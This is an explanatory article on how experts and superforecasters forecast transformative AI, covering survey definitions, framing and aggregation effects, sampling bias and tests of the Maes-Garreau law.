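# Who forecasts transformative AI, and how forecasters change their minds

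## What is being forecast, who makes the forecasts and how are they judged?

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence estimate when machines will match or surpass people at most kinds of work, or change society on a scale with few historical precedents. The forecasters include machine-learning researchers, company heads, economists, futurists and people with a proven record of predicting elections and wars. Their dates range from a few years to more than a century away. The dates vary partly because forecasters disagree about the technology, and partly because they have different events in mind or give a single year without showing how unsure they are.

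### The events

*Transformative AI* is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because the definition specifies an effect rather than a type of system, a system that only did laboratory research could qualify if it sped up science enough, while a machine that could do any job would not qualify as long as nobody used it.

*High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) is defined by what machines can do. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) defined it as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A later round of the same survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about feasibility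 rather than adoption. An earlier survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), used the term for a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. That is a much lower bar, so all else equal it should produce earlier dates.

*Full automation of labour*, which comes from the same surveys as the stricter HLMI, is the point at which, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, the two events should arrive close together, but answers vary a good deal with the wording. The definition is easy to misread. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) drafted mostly by language models, wrongly describes full automation of labour as requiring economic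 deployment as well as capability. Respondents had explicit instructions not to treat deployment as a requirement, though Grace and colleagues suspect that some did so anyway.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) has no agreed definition, so a forecast date means little unless the reader knows which definition the forecaster used. Sarma and colleagues use the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which presents results from a repeated survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), gives a much more precise definition. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the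 occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour.

These events can be far apart. Suppose a product were better at desk work than nearly every accountant, lawyer and programmer, but cost three times as much as they do and had no body. It could count as AGI under LEAP's definition. It would not be HLMI, because it would be too expensive and could not do physical jobs such as wiring a house. For the same reasons, labour would remain well short of fully automatable. Whether the product was transformative would depend on how many firms bought it and how they used it.

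The *Singularity* is a hypothesised point at which machine intelligence improves so fast that nobody can foresee what comes after. Someone can expect HLMI soon and still think the Singularity will never happen, so survey designers ask separately about what follows HLMI. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that HLMI exists and give the probability that machines will greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and within thirty. Grace and colleagues asked a similar question with a two-year limit.

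### From a year to a curve

Forecasters use *timeline* to mean a probability distribution over the dates when an event might happen. They usually draw it as a cumulative curve, whose height at each future year is the probability that the event will have happened by then. The curve never falls, and it may level off below 100% if the forecaster thinks the event might never happen. The *median date* is the year in which the curve crosses 50%.

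Ana, an invented forecaster, gives HLMI a 10% chance within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45. Those two points don't determine her whole probability curve, so an analyst has to fill in the rest. Grace and colleagues do this with a gamma distribution, which has a long right-hand tail and is fully determined by two numbers, a shape and a scale. The gamma curve through Ana's points has a shape of about 1.23 and a scale of about 49 years. Ben, another invented forecaster, has the same median but is much surer of it. His forecast follows an ordinary bell curve, with a 10% chance within 35 years and a 90% chance within 55.

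| Years from now | Ana: chance that HLMI has arrived | Ben: chance that HLMI has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | under 1% |
| 20 | 24% | under 1% |
| 35 | 41% | 10% |
| 45 | 50% | 50% |
| 55 | 58% | 90% |
| 100 | 82% | over 99% |

Ana and Ben have the same median forecast, 45 years, but Ana's probability is spread much more widely. She gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, which Ben regards as close to impossible, and an 18% chance of taking more than a century, which Ben rules out. A ministry that plans ten years ahead should therefore treat the two forecasts quite differently. The middle half of Ana's probability runs from about 21 to about 83 years, and the long tail raises her mean to about 60 years.

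Much of that detail comes from the gamma distribution, since Ana stated only two numbers. Real surveys usually collect three points per person, which helps, but the analyst still has to guess the ends of the curve. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asks for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles on many of its questions, and warns that its fitted curves may be less reliable outside that range.

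A group's forecasts can be combined in different ways. Grace and colleagues average all the respondents' curves year by year and take the median from the averaged curve. Murphy and colleagues mostly take each panellist's own median and report the middle one. If a fifth of a panel is certain of HLMI within ten years and everyone else is certain that it will take more than fifty, the averaged curve gives a 20% probability at ten years, which no one on the panel holds. The middle panellist's median is more than fifty years away, and a reader could not tell from it that a fifth of the panel disagreed.

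Forecasts also depend on the conditions in the question. Respondents to the HLMI question are supposed to assume that human scientific activity continues without major disruption, even if they fear a great war. For LEAP's AGI question, panellists first give the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then say when, assuming that it happens. A panellist who answers 80% and gives a median of 2060 puts a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) on the event by 2060, so her unconditional median is later. The panel might also not agree that AGI exists until some years after it is built.

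### Calibration and the Brier score

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. About one in five of the events that a forecaster gives a 20% chance should happen. Testing this takes many forecasts, because a single outcome can't show whether a 20% forecast was well calibrated. A forecaster can also be well calibrated and still know very little. In a town where it rains on three days out of ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help people tell which days will be wet.

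The *Brier score* also rewards telling the wet days from the dry ones. For each question, take the forecast probability *p*, subtract the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and square the result. Then average over the *N* questions:

B = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A lower score is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Suppose developers reach three of ten AI milestones by the deadline. Carla gives all ten a probability of 30%, so she scores (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.21. Dev gives 0% to five milestones, none of which developers reach, and 60% to the other five, which include the three successes. He scores (3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.12. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Dev scores better because he had some idea which milestones developers would reach. If he had said 90% instead of 60%, he would have been overconfident,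 and his score would have worsened to 0.165.

Because the error is squared, forecasters can expect the best score when they report what they believe. If Carla believes that an event has a 70% chance and reports *q*, her expected score is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q². This is lowest, at 0.21, when q = 0.7. Reporting certainty would raise it to 0.30, and reporting 50% would raise it to 0.25. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*. Witkowski and colleagues (2021) trace such rules back at least to the meteorologists of the 1950s, who wanted both to encourage truthful forecasts and to compare forecasters. The incentive to be truthful weakens when prize money is not proportional to the score. Murphy and colleagues note that large prizes for the top performers can lead people to report more extreme numbers than they believe.

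Dates for HLMI or AGI are hard to judge in this way. Until the event happens, only the early part of each probability curve can be tested. Someone who gave a 90% chance of arrival by 2025 gets a very poor Brier score of 0.81 on that question, while someone who gave 10% gets 0.01. But two people with medians of 2040 and 2090 may both have put so little probability on the years so far that their scores barely differ. Researchers therefore score forecasters on nearer questions (benchmark results, investment, the share of taxi rides without a driver) and hope that skill on these carries over to the distant ones. It is not yet known whether it does, and Murphy and colleagues plan to study how short-range accuracy relates to long-range views.

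One of the nearer-term quantities forecasters use most is the *time horizon*, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled human two hours, however long the model itself takes.

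### The forecasters and the four main sources

Surveys of AI researchers select people for their knowledge of AI, whereas *superforecasters* are selected for their accuracy. Murphy and colleagues describe two routes into the group. Most members finished a year in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, launched in 2011. Others later did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and were added by its parent company. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), the original selection used only a person's accuracy rank at the end of a season, which lasted roughly nine months and had more than 100 questions. Those questions were mostly geopolitical and resolved within months. Superforecasters have therefore shown that they can estimate probabilities well, but they may not know much about neural networks or forecast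 as well over thirty years.

**The MIRI dataset** is a collection of public predictions of human-level AI. It was gathered for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and later edited by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The forecasters were not recruited, but included because a compiler found their public statements about when human-level AI would arrive. They did not answer a common question. Each had their own notion of human-level AI, and many named a year without a probability, so an editor had to interpret each statement. No one paid them for accuracy, though their reputations may have been at stake. The dataset's advantage is that its predictions go back a long way, which no survey can now match.

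**ESPAI.** AI Impacts also runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. For the first round, in May and June 2016, Grace and colleagues wrote to all 1,634 authors they could contact from the 2015 NIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. The invitation did not mention the survey's topic, to avoid attracting only people with strong views. Respondents estimated when HLMI or full automation of labour would arrive, and when AI would reach a random selection from 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry. Some gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached, and others gave the probability of reaching it within a given number of years. The team ran a very similar survey in 2022 and a much larger one in 2023, which invited authors from six publication venues and received 2,778 responses. Each round draws a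 new sample, so a shift between rounds can reflect different respondents as well as changed minds. Grace and colleagues offered a reward for finishing the 2016 survey, and Murphy and colleagues confirm that payment in the series did not depend on accuracy.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Only 32 of the experts worked on AI, because the organisers were interested in all threats to humanity. The rest specialised in biological risks, nuclear weapons, climate or long-run risk in general. Participants forecast alone at first, then in teams, and had to explain their forecasts to people who disagreed. The questions covered periods from the next couple of years to the end of the century, and the organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the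 superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good and in which worry about AI is common, so comparing the two groups partly means comparing social circles.

The Forecasting Research Institute began its **LEAP** panel in June 2025 and intends to question the same people every month for at least three years, repeating some questions annually. Murphy and colleagues count 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three waves: 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The recruiters sought experts whom a policymaker might consult, such as highly cited authors, staff who had worked on leading models and researchers at think tanks. About 28% of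 those who accepted had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, and only 8% worked at a top AI laboratory, compared with 18% of those invited. The analysts reweight the answers to correct for both differences.

Each LEAP survey has five or six questions, with background data and written rules for deciding the outcome. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters $1,000. Accuracy earns additional prizes, based on the Brier score for yes-or-no questions and a related proper scoring rule for numerical ones. Where no outside data will exist, the panel supplies the answer, which makes some results easy to misread. One question asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The Institute at first reported the replies as the probabilities of the three scenarios. Readers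 on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a predicted share of votes is different from a probability, since a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win. The Institute accepted the point, and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), now gives the figures as shares of the panel.

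## How much do the wording of the question and the choice of respondents change the date?

Survey designers can measure how much wording changes a forecast date by dividing respondents at random and asking each group the same question in different words. The format of the question alone can double the expected wait for HLMI, and asking about occupations instead of tasks can add more than half a century. Any difference between young and old forecasters, or between professors and company employees, has to be compared with effects of that size.

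### Giving a year or giving a probability

AI Impacts asks about dates in two formats. In the *fixed-years* framing, respondents estimate the probability that HLMI will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. In the *fixed-probabilities* framing, they estimate how many years it will take for that probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The format should not matter to someone with a settled probability curve, because both sets of answers would be points on that curve.

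*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a late-2019 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The fixed-probabilities framing produced timelines 57% shorter than the other framing, which would turn a 40-year wait into one of about 17 years. A simple analysis also showed a large difference between people educated in Asia and in North America, but in an analysis that combined the framing with respondents' personal characteristics, only the framing significantly predicted the date.

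In every round of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues found that the fixed-probabilities group gave earlier dates than the fixed-years group. In 2023 the fixed-probabilities group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the fixed-years group put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers. The fixed-probabilities format alone would have given 2040, and the fixed-years format alone would have given 2057.

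The effect appears in the raw answers, before anyone fits a curve to them. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and listed the median reply to each question.

| Event | Median replies, fixed years | Median replies, fixed probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 | 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20, 90% within 50 |
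| Full automation of labour | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 | 10% within 40 years, 50% within 70, 90% within 100 |

The chance of HLMI within 20 years is 30% in one column and 50% in the other. The effect also appears in forecasts about familiar jobs. The median answer in the fixed-years group was a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, but only about 15% of the fixed-probabilities group thought the chance would reach 50% later than 2043.

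Changing the definition of the event seems to matter less than changing the format. Zhang and colleagues asked their new respondents about machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The 2016 definition was harder to meet because it required every task. Yet the new 50% date was 2060, while the 2016 answers gave 2058 when reanalysed with the same method. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the definition, because the respondents were also different people answering three years later.

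### Tasks and occupations

In 2016, respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years and a 50% chance of full automation of labour within about 120 years. Every later round has shown a similar gap. The figures for the fourth round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, come from a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

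| Survey round | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The dates are far apart and in the wrong order. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all the tasks that make up any job. Full automation requires only that such machines could be built, so it should arrive no later than HLMI, and its probability by any given year should be at least as high.

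AI Impacts put only one of the two questions to each person, so the difference in dates doesn't show that any one respondent was inconsistent. In the 2023 survey, 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about full automation. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views. If they had firm beliefs about when machines will outperform people at everything, their dates would have been close.

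AI Impacts told only the HLMI group to assume that science continues without major disruption, so the full-automation group could allow for wars and other disasters, but this difference is unlikely to explain the gap between their forecasts. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the published curves, the probability of HLMI reaches 50% in 2047, while that of full automation reaches only 20% in 2051. If the assumption explained the whole gap, full automation would also have a 50% chance by 2047 if nothing disrupted science. Its overall chance by then is at most 20%, so the chance of avoiding disruption could be no more than 40% (0.2 / 0.5). Researchers would have to think that a major disruption to science before 2047 is at least 60% likely, and it is hard to believe that they are so pessimistic.

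Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they point to the earlier questions. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who wasn't asked to.

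Respondents may also have taken a "task" to be something narrow and well specified, and a job to include vague responsibilities and decisions about what to do next. Some may have thought of tasks as desk work and of occupations as including manual work, although the survey's own list of 39 tasks included folding laundry and installing the wiring in a house. They would also have had to expect robotics to lag behind desk work by half a century, even with very capable machines helping the engineers. If respondents were instead thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, they must have expected firms to keep paying people for decades to do work that machines could do better and more cheaply.

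The earlier questions and the ambiguity of "task" seem the most plausible explanations, but the published results don't show how much each contributes. AI Impacts could test the effect of the earlier questions by asking some people about full automation without mentioning particular jobs first.

The late dates are also less reliable than they look. When asked about fixed years, the median respondent gave full automation only a 10% chance within 50 years, the longest period in the question. The year in which that person's probability would reach 50% therefore comes largely from the fitted curve. Zhang and colleagues point out that a gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, even if the respondent thinks the event may never happen.

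### Combining the curves

Grace and colleagues average the respondents' probabilities for each year, but an analyst could take the median instead. If five people give full automation by 2060 a chance of 0%, 1%, 2%, 40% and 90%, the mean is about 27% and the median is 2%.

The real answers are almost as lopsided. Adamczewski found that for 2040 and 2060 a large majority of respondents gave full automation a very low probability, while a minority gave it a high one and pulled up the mean. For 2080 and 2100 the answers form two clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. By 2500 most respondents' curves are close to 100%, but the remaining doubters hold the mean down. The median curve therefore starts lower than the mean curve, climbs more steeply and ends higher. The mean curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

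The 50% date changes much less, because the curves cross near the middle. Zhang and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers, then took the median shape and the median scale. This moved the 2016 survey's date for HLMI from 2061 to 2058 and made little difference to the 2019 survey's date. The choice of method therefore matters more to someone preparing for an event with a 10% or 20% chance than to someone who wants only the median date.

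Experts on forecasting disagree about the best way to combine forecasts. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that taking the median of the curve parameters gives more accurate forecasts, and they value its resistance to outliers. Adamczewski also uses a median, but has very little confidence that it improves on the mean. He considers taking the geometric mean of the odds, p / (1 − p), which gives more weight to extreme forecasts than the ordinary mean does. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%. If the lower forecast is 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean barely changes, to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.0%. This method fails on the ESPAI data because many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, and a single 0% can make the combined forecast zero.

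Averaging the years doesn't work either, because a few people typed enormous numbers. The mean time until a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years.

Adamczewski also pools the HLMI and full-automation answers with equal weight, treating them as two wordings of one question. The pooled curve reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. He argues that people will remember only one headline date, and that publishing two lets them choose the one they prefer. But if the two groups understood the questions differently, 2073 combines answers about different things. The pooled date also doesn't show how much individuals differ. For 2048, a quarter of the individual curves are below 1% and another quarter are above 60%.

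### Who enters the field, who answers and who gets quoted

People who expect little from AI are less likely to make a career of it, so a survey of machine-learning authors may over-represent those who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, as Sarma and colleagues note. A higher response rate would not correct this, because the survey only reaches people who entered the field. In the first waves of LEAP, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, and the median member of the public expected 10%. This gap doesn't measure the bias, because experts may also expect more because they know more about the technology.

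The sample narrows again when people decide whether to reply. About 20% of the researchers whom Zhang and colleagues contacted in 2019 responded. They were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities and had a lower h-index, a measure of how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite that work. The team saw no worrying bias in these differences. Of the 524 who responded, 214 skipped the forecasting questions, and another 12 gave probabilities that did not rise with time as they should. The final analysis used 296 people.

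Grace and colleagues also found that most groups responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 round, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. The team thinks the survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which it draws its sample.

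Checks like these compare citations, employers and other facts that researchers can look up for everyone invited. They can't show what dates the majority who didn't respond would have given. Two professors with the same age and citation count may differ in how exciting they find AI, and the more excited one may be more likely to respond.

LEAP's organisers also corrected for the differences they could measure. An analyst can reduce the share of experts with ties to effective altruism from 28% to 14%, their share of those invited, by giving each of them a weight of 0.5 (14 / 28) and everyone else a weight of about 1.19 (86 / 72). Murphy and colleagues did this for several characteristics, including age, experience, education and work at a top AI laboratory. Correcting for one characteristic shifts the balance of the others, so the procedure, which pollsters call *raking*, cycles through them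 repeatedly. Raking brought the effective-altruist share down to 12% and doubled the share from top laboratories to 16%.

The weights made no substantial difference to any of the panel's aggregate results, but they could not have moved the averages very far anyway. Suppose the panellists with ties to effective altruism gave some event a 40% chance and everyone else gave it 20%. The unweighted average would be 25.6% and the corrected one 22.8%, so even a twofold disagreement between the groups would shift the result by less than three percentage points. Raking also doesn't correct for unmeasured differences between people who joined the panel and people who refused. These differences could be large, because only about 280 of the roughly 4,000 people whom the organisers listed in their four expert categories completed a survey.

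A more serious problem is that collections of public predictions, such as the MIRI dataset, probably over-represent confident and surprising dates. Researchers with no firm view have little reason to say so, and editors have little reason to print it. It is hard to say whether this makes the dates too early or too late on average.

Surveys avoid this problem when they collect answers, but it can return when others quote the results. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 ESPAI results. Seven gave a date for human-level performance, and of these, six mentioned only HLMI and one mentioned both HLMI and full automation. Most of their readers would have seen the 2047 date for HLMI but not the 2116 date that a similar group of researchers gave when asked a similar question about full automation.

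### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

A figure can change meaning between the questionnaire and the summary, as happened when the Forecasting Research Institute at first mistakenly reported predicted votes as probabilities. The question was in LEAP's first wave, and the Institute described three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher with occasional guidance. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. A "moderate" scenario lies between them.

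On average, the experts predicted that 23% of the panel would choose rapid progress as the best match for reality and 28% would choose slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. When Murphy and colleagues released the results on 10 November 2025, they presented the 23% and 28% as the chances of rapid and slow progress.

The share of votes a forecaster predicts for an outcome can be far from the probability she gives that outcome. Eva, an invented panellist, thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. If it happens, she expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, she expects 15% to choose "rapid" anyway, because panellists will judge the same evidence differently. Her best forecast of the "rapid" vote is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15% = 21.5%, more than twice her probability of rapid progress.

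Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum also noted that the summary had left out the words "best match". A panellist who expected AI to improve much less than in the slow scenario still had to choose "slow", because it was the lowest option. The 28% was therefore not a forecast that the slow scenario would come true as described. One critic thought this scenario already required so much progress that calling it "slow" could lead people to expect more. An author of the report replied that others believed AI had already reached that level, and that adding scenarios would make the survey more burdensome. Only a trial with different scenarios could show how much the choice of the lowest one affected the answers.

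The Institute asked about votes because it wanted an answer it could score. People in 2030 may disagree about which scenario has come true, but anyone can count the panel's choices. One critic suggested asking separately for each panellist's own probability, which the Institute would not have to score.

By early December 2025 the Institute had corrected both the announcement and the paper. The new wording matches the question, but it is still unclear how respondents understood that question. The scenarios and instructions were more than three pages long, and one superforecaster said he had given his own probabilities by mistake. If others did the same, the 23% mixes predicted votes with personal probabilities, and no later analysis can separate them.

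## Do people predict that AI will arrive just within their own lifetimes?

According to the *Maes-Garreau law*, people tend to predict that an exciting technology will arrive shortly before they die. If this were true of AI, forecasts might reflect the forecasters' ages and hopes more than the state of the technology. Researchers who tested the law on public predictions of human-level AI found little sign of it, but their samples were small and the law was originally about predictions of a different event.

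### Maes's plot and Kelly's law

The idea comes from Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. As Kevin Kelly (2007) tells it in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers, a hypothetical procedure called *uploading*. They thought that a superhuman AI would quickly work out how to do this, so they only had to stay alive until the Singularity. These colleagues were all men, and Maes suggested that women might feel less need to live on in a machine because pregnancy already gives them a physical experience of making a copy of themselves.

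In 1993 Maes gave a talk in Linz, Austria, called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". Rodney Brooks, one of her colleagues, later described it in his book *Flesh and Machines*. Maes had looked for everyone who had publicly predicted uploading, and plotted the dates they gave against the years they would turn seventy. According to Brooks, the years matched for each of them. Nobody can check this, because Maes didn't write up the talk or keep the data. In the passage that Kelly quotes, Brooks doesn't mention how many people were in the plot.

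Kelly then did a small search of his own, collecting all the predictions of the Singularity he could find, with a researcher's help, along with the predictors' birthdates. Half of the predictions placed the Singularity before the predictor's death, assuming everyone lives to 100. Joel Garreau, a journalist, had noticed a similar hope about other technologies, so Kelly named the law after both him and Maes. Kelly wrote that "Most favorable predictions about future technology will fall within the Maes-Garreau Point", the latest date a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive.

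Maes's plot suggests a strong version of the law, in which the predicted date falls at the end of the predictor's life, while Kelly's count supports at most a weak version, in which the date falls somewhere within the predictor's lifetime. The weak version can hold even if predictors are unbiased. For a 30-year-old who expects to live to 80, any date in the next 50 years fits. Assuming a life of 100 years makes the weak version easier to satisfy, yet only half of Kelly's cases fitted under that assumption.

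Kelly also argues that people find it hard to imagine the world after their own deaths, so they place the events they can imagine within their own lives. This explanation doesn't depend on a wish to survive, so it should apply to disasters as much as to cures, although his law mentions only favourable predictions.

### Turning the law into a test

Subtracting the year each predictor expects AI to arrive from their expected year of death gives the number of years they would live after its arrival. If the strong version is true, these differences should cluster near zero. If only the weak version is true, most of them should be positive, but they could be any size.

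Farid, Greta and Hugo are invented predictors who all published their dates in 2000.

| Predictor | Born | Predicted year | Difference if life ends at 80 | At 70 | At 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farid | 1950 | 2028 | +2 | −8 | +22 |
| Greta | 1970 | 2020 | +30 | +20 | +50 |
| Hugo | 1930 | 2060 | −50 | −60 | −30 |

If we assume a lifespan of 80 years, Farid fits the strong version, Greta fits only the weak one, and Hugo fits neither. But Farid's near-perfect match disappears if we use Maes's 70 years or Kelly's 100. An analyst who tried several lifespans could probably find one that made a small group look superstitious, so the analyst has to choose the lifespan before looking at the dates.

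The predictors also have to differ in age. Suppose everyone at a conference is 55 and says AI is 25 years away because that is the conventional answer. With a lifespan of 80, every difference is zero, even if nobody has thought about death. A wider range of ages would distinguish this from the strong version, under which 40-year-olds would say 40 years and 70-year-olds would say ten. If both groups said 25, the differences would be +15 for the younger group and −15 for the older one.

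### How close the predictions come

Stuart Armstrong's blog post *AI timeline predictions* (2012) reported the first test on the MIRI dataset, which then contained 257 predictions, 95 of them with some kind of date for human-level AI. His collaborator Kaj Sotala assumed that everyone would live to 80, or to their current age if they were already older. He used only each person's earliest prediction, so that a few prolific predictors wouldn't dominate the result. Of the remaining 37 predictions, six (16%) were within five years of the predictor's expected death.

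Sotala listed all 37 differences in a comment under the post. The middle half of the predictions ran from ten years before the predictor's expected death to 30 years after it, and the extremes were 41 years before and 184 years after. With such a wide spread, the median of two years after expected death does little to support the law.

Six predictions close to zero is also only about two more than one would expect by chance, a difference that could easily be luck. In Sotala's list, 29 of the 37 predictions fall in the 76 years from 41 years before death to 34 years after. If those 29 were spread evenly, about four of them (29 × 11 / 76) would land in the 11 years centred on zero.

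Sotala could use more of the data for the weak version, because he only needed to know whether the predictor would still be alive at the predicted date. He counted 65 predictions, 31 within the predictor's lifetime and 34 after it. With one prediction per person, the figures were 19 and 27. Kelly's law requires a majority to fall within the predictor's lifetime, and neither count shows one. However, Kelly wrote about *favourable* predictions, while the MIRI dataset also includes people who had no particular wish to see human-level AI.

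The published paper, *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), gives different numbers. It used 55 predictions and found that 12 (22%) put AI's arrival within five years of the predictor's expected death. The larger total probably includes several predictions by the same people. By either count, about four in five predictions put AI's arrival more than five years before or after the predictor's expected death.

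A five-year window is narrow, however, compared with the uncertainty in the dates. Armstrong had to reduce each statement to a single date, and he used the midpoint when someone gave a range. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that this method could put "within about 100 years" some 50 years earlier than "in about 100 years", though the speakers probably meant much the same. Errors like this could scatter dates that had clustered around the predictors' deaths. But they would have to affect a large share of the predictions to turn a match as good as the one Brooks described into the spread that Sotala found.

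Armstrong and Sotala found more support for a rival pattern, in which predictors always place AI about 15 to 25 years away. Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 by non-experts (39%). The usual explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the predictor's work seem relevant, but far enough away that nobody can prove it wrong during the predictor's career. Armstrong and Sotala call the evidence for this weak.

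This habit can look like the Maes-Garreau law when the predictors are the right age. Someone who was 48 in 1993 and expected uploading in 22 years would have placed it in the year he turned 70. If Maes's colleagues were mostly in their forties, a shared guess of 20 to 30 years might have produced much of the match in her plot. Armstrong thought that predictors aged about 50 might be slightly more likely than others to put AI just within their lifetimes, but he considered the effect very weak.

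### What the correlation can rule out

Another way to test the law is to check whether older people expect a shorter wait for AI. If everyone predicted that AI would arrive in the year they turned 80, each extra year of age would shorten the wait by a year, and the correlation between age and predicted time to AI would be −1. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 in its edited version of the MIRI dataset. Older predictors expected AI very slightly sooner, but there was almost no relationship between age and the predicted wait.

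How much weight this deserves depends on how many people it is based on. AI Impacts counts 65 predictions in the edited dataset but doesn't say how many had both a usable date and a known age. Its groups of predictors add up to 59 with a usable date, and the number who also had a known age may be smaller.

Statisticians usually find the uncertainty in a correlation *r* by converting it to another scale, where the error is close to a normal distribution:

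z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For *n* people, the 95% range extends 1.96 / √(n − 3) on either side of z, and the analyst then converts both ends back into correlations. With 65 people the margin is about 0.25, so the 95% range for the correlation is −0.26 to 0.23. With 59 people the range is −0.27 to 0.24, and with 40 it is −0.33 to 0.30. The real uncertainty is larger, because these ranges assume a random sample and a collection of public statements isn't one.

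A looser form of the law might fit within that range. Suppose that everyone predicts AI for the year they turn 80, plus or minus a random error with a standard deviation of 30 years. If the predictors' ages have a standard deviation of 12 years, the expected correlation is −12 / √(12² + 30²), or about −0.37, which is outside the range even for only 40 people. But the differences in Sotala's list have a standard deviation of about 44 years. Errors of that size would give a correlation of about −0.26, which is right at the edge of the range for 65 people. The data therefore count against a fairly tight link between the predicted date of AI and the predictor's death, but they can't exclude a weak link, which wouldn't explain much about anyone's date.

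A few very distant predictions may also have distorted the result. In the edited dataset, the median year by which people thought human-level AI more likely than not was 2037, while the mean was 2067. AI Impacts warns that extreme outliers strongly influence the means, and they can also affect an ordinary correlation. A rank correlation, which uses the order of the dates instead of the number of years between them, would be less sensitive to these outliers.

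### Hopes, generations and public statements

The best objection to these tests is that they may concern the wrong event. AI Impacts argues that if people choose dates because they want to avoid death, the effect should be much stronger in predictions of uploading and the Singularity, which might save them fairly directly, than in predictions of human-level AI. The law could therefore hold for Maes's colleagues but not for most people in the MIRI dataset.

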